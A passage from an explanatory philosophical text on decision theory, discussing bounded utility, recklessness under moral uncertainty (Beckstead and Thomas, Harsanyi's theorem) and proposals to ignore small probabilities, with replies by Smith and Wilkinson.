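One reply is that nobody has to choose the bound K. Utilities describe an agent's preferences, so we can find K by asking how small a probability must be before no prize would be good enough. An agent's exchange rate between money and leisure is arbitrary in the same sense, and it doesn't make the agent irrational. Cramer's square root and Bernoulli's logarithm also reflect particular attitudes to risk.

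This is convincing for personal preferences but less so for moral theories, which are supposed to tell people what to prefer. A moral theory that counts every life equally needs no such constant, but a bounded theory has to justify the one it uses. If the right value is vague, then what to do is also vague in every case where the value matters.

Every choice of K also involves a trade-off. A low K makes the agent extremely cautious when only a few million lives are at stake. A high K makes lives count almost equally in all familiar cases, but it also permits gambles that look reckless, such as the one in a trillion chance, which the agent takes when K = 10^20. The ceiling then rules out only gambles that have even smaller chances or require giving up even larger sure goods, and a person who objects to recklessness probably objected to this gamble too.

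Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent who averages over theories with and without a ceiling on utility will be reckless even if almost certain that there is a ceiling. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, as does every moral theory the agent finds possible, and that the agent prefers one option to another whenever all these theories rank it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with positive weights. If one of those functions is unbounded, the sum is too, however small that function's weight, and this makes the agent reckless.

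Beckstead and Thomas accept that this may be a reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. For example, an agent could follow the theory they find most probable. This avoids recklessness if that theory is bounded, but the agent then ignores every other theory, even when the most probable one ranks the options equally and all the others rank the same option first.

### Ignoring small probabilities

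Instead of bounding utility, an agent could ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, as Nicolas Bernoulli thought people do. Monton and Nicholas Smith have defended modern versions of this theory. The choice of threshold, which worried Cramer, is a problem for the theory but not its worst one.

If an agent ignores every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, its choices depend on how finely we describe outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If we count them as separate outcomes, the agent ignores them all and sees no value in the offer. Ignoring small probabilities also violates dominance. If two options differ only in an event whose probability is below the threshold, the agent is indifferent between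 them, even if one would save a million lives in that event with no downside.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the theory by having the agent ignore the extreme ends of a gamble instead of individual outcomes. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the agent sets aside the best results whose combined probability is below the threshold, and does the same with the worst, considering them only to break ties. This avoids the problem of fine descriptions and respects dominance. But creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is then no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. If value is unbounded, the agent will also give up any sure good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize, which is hardly more sensible than doing so for a 1 in 100,000 chance.

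Smith defends a threshold by arguing that people can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a reasonable rule must tolerate small errors. Since we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we should also be allowed to ignore those with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore everything below ε, we may also ignore everything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually every outcome.
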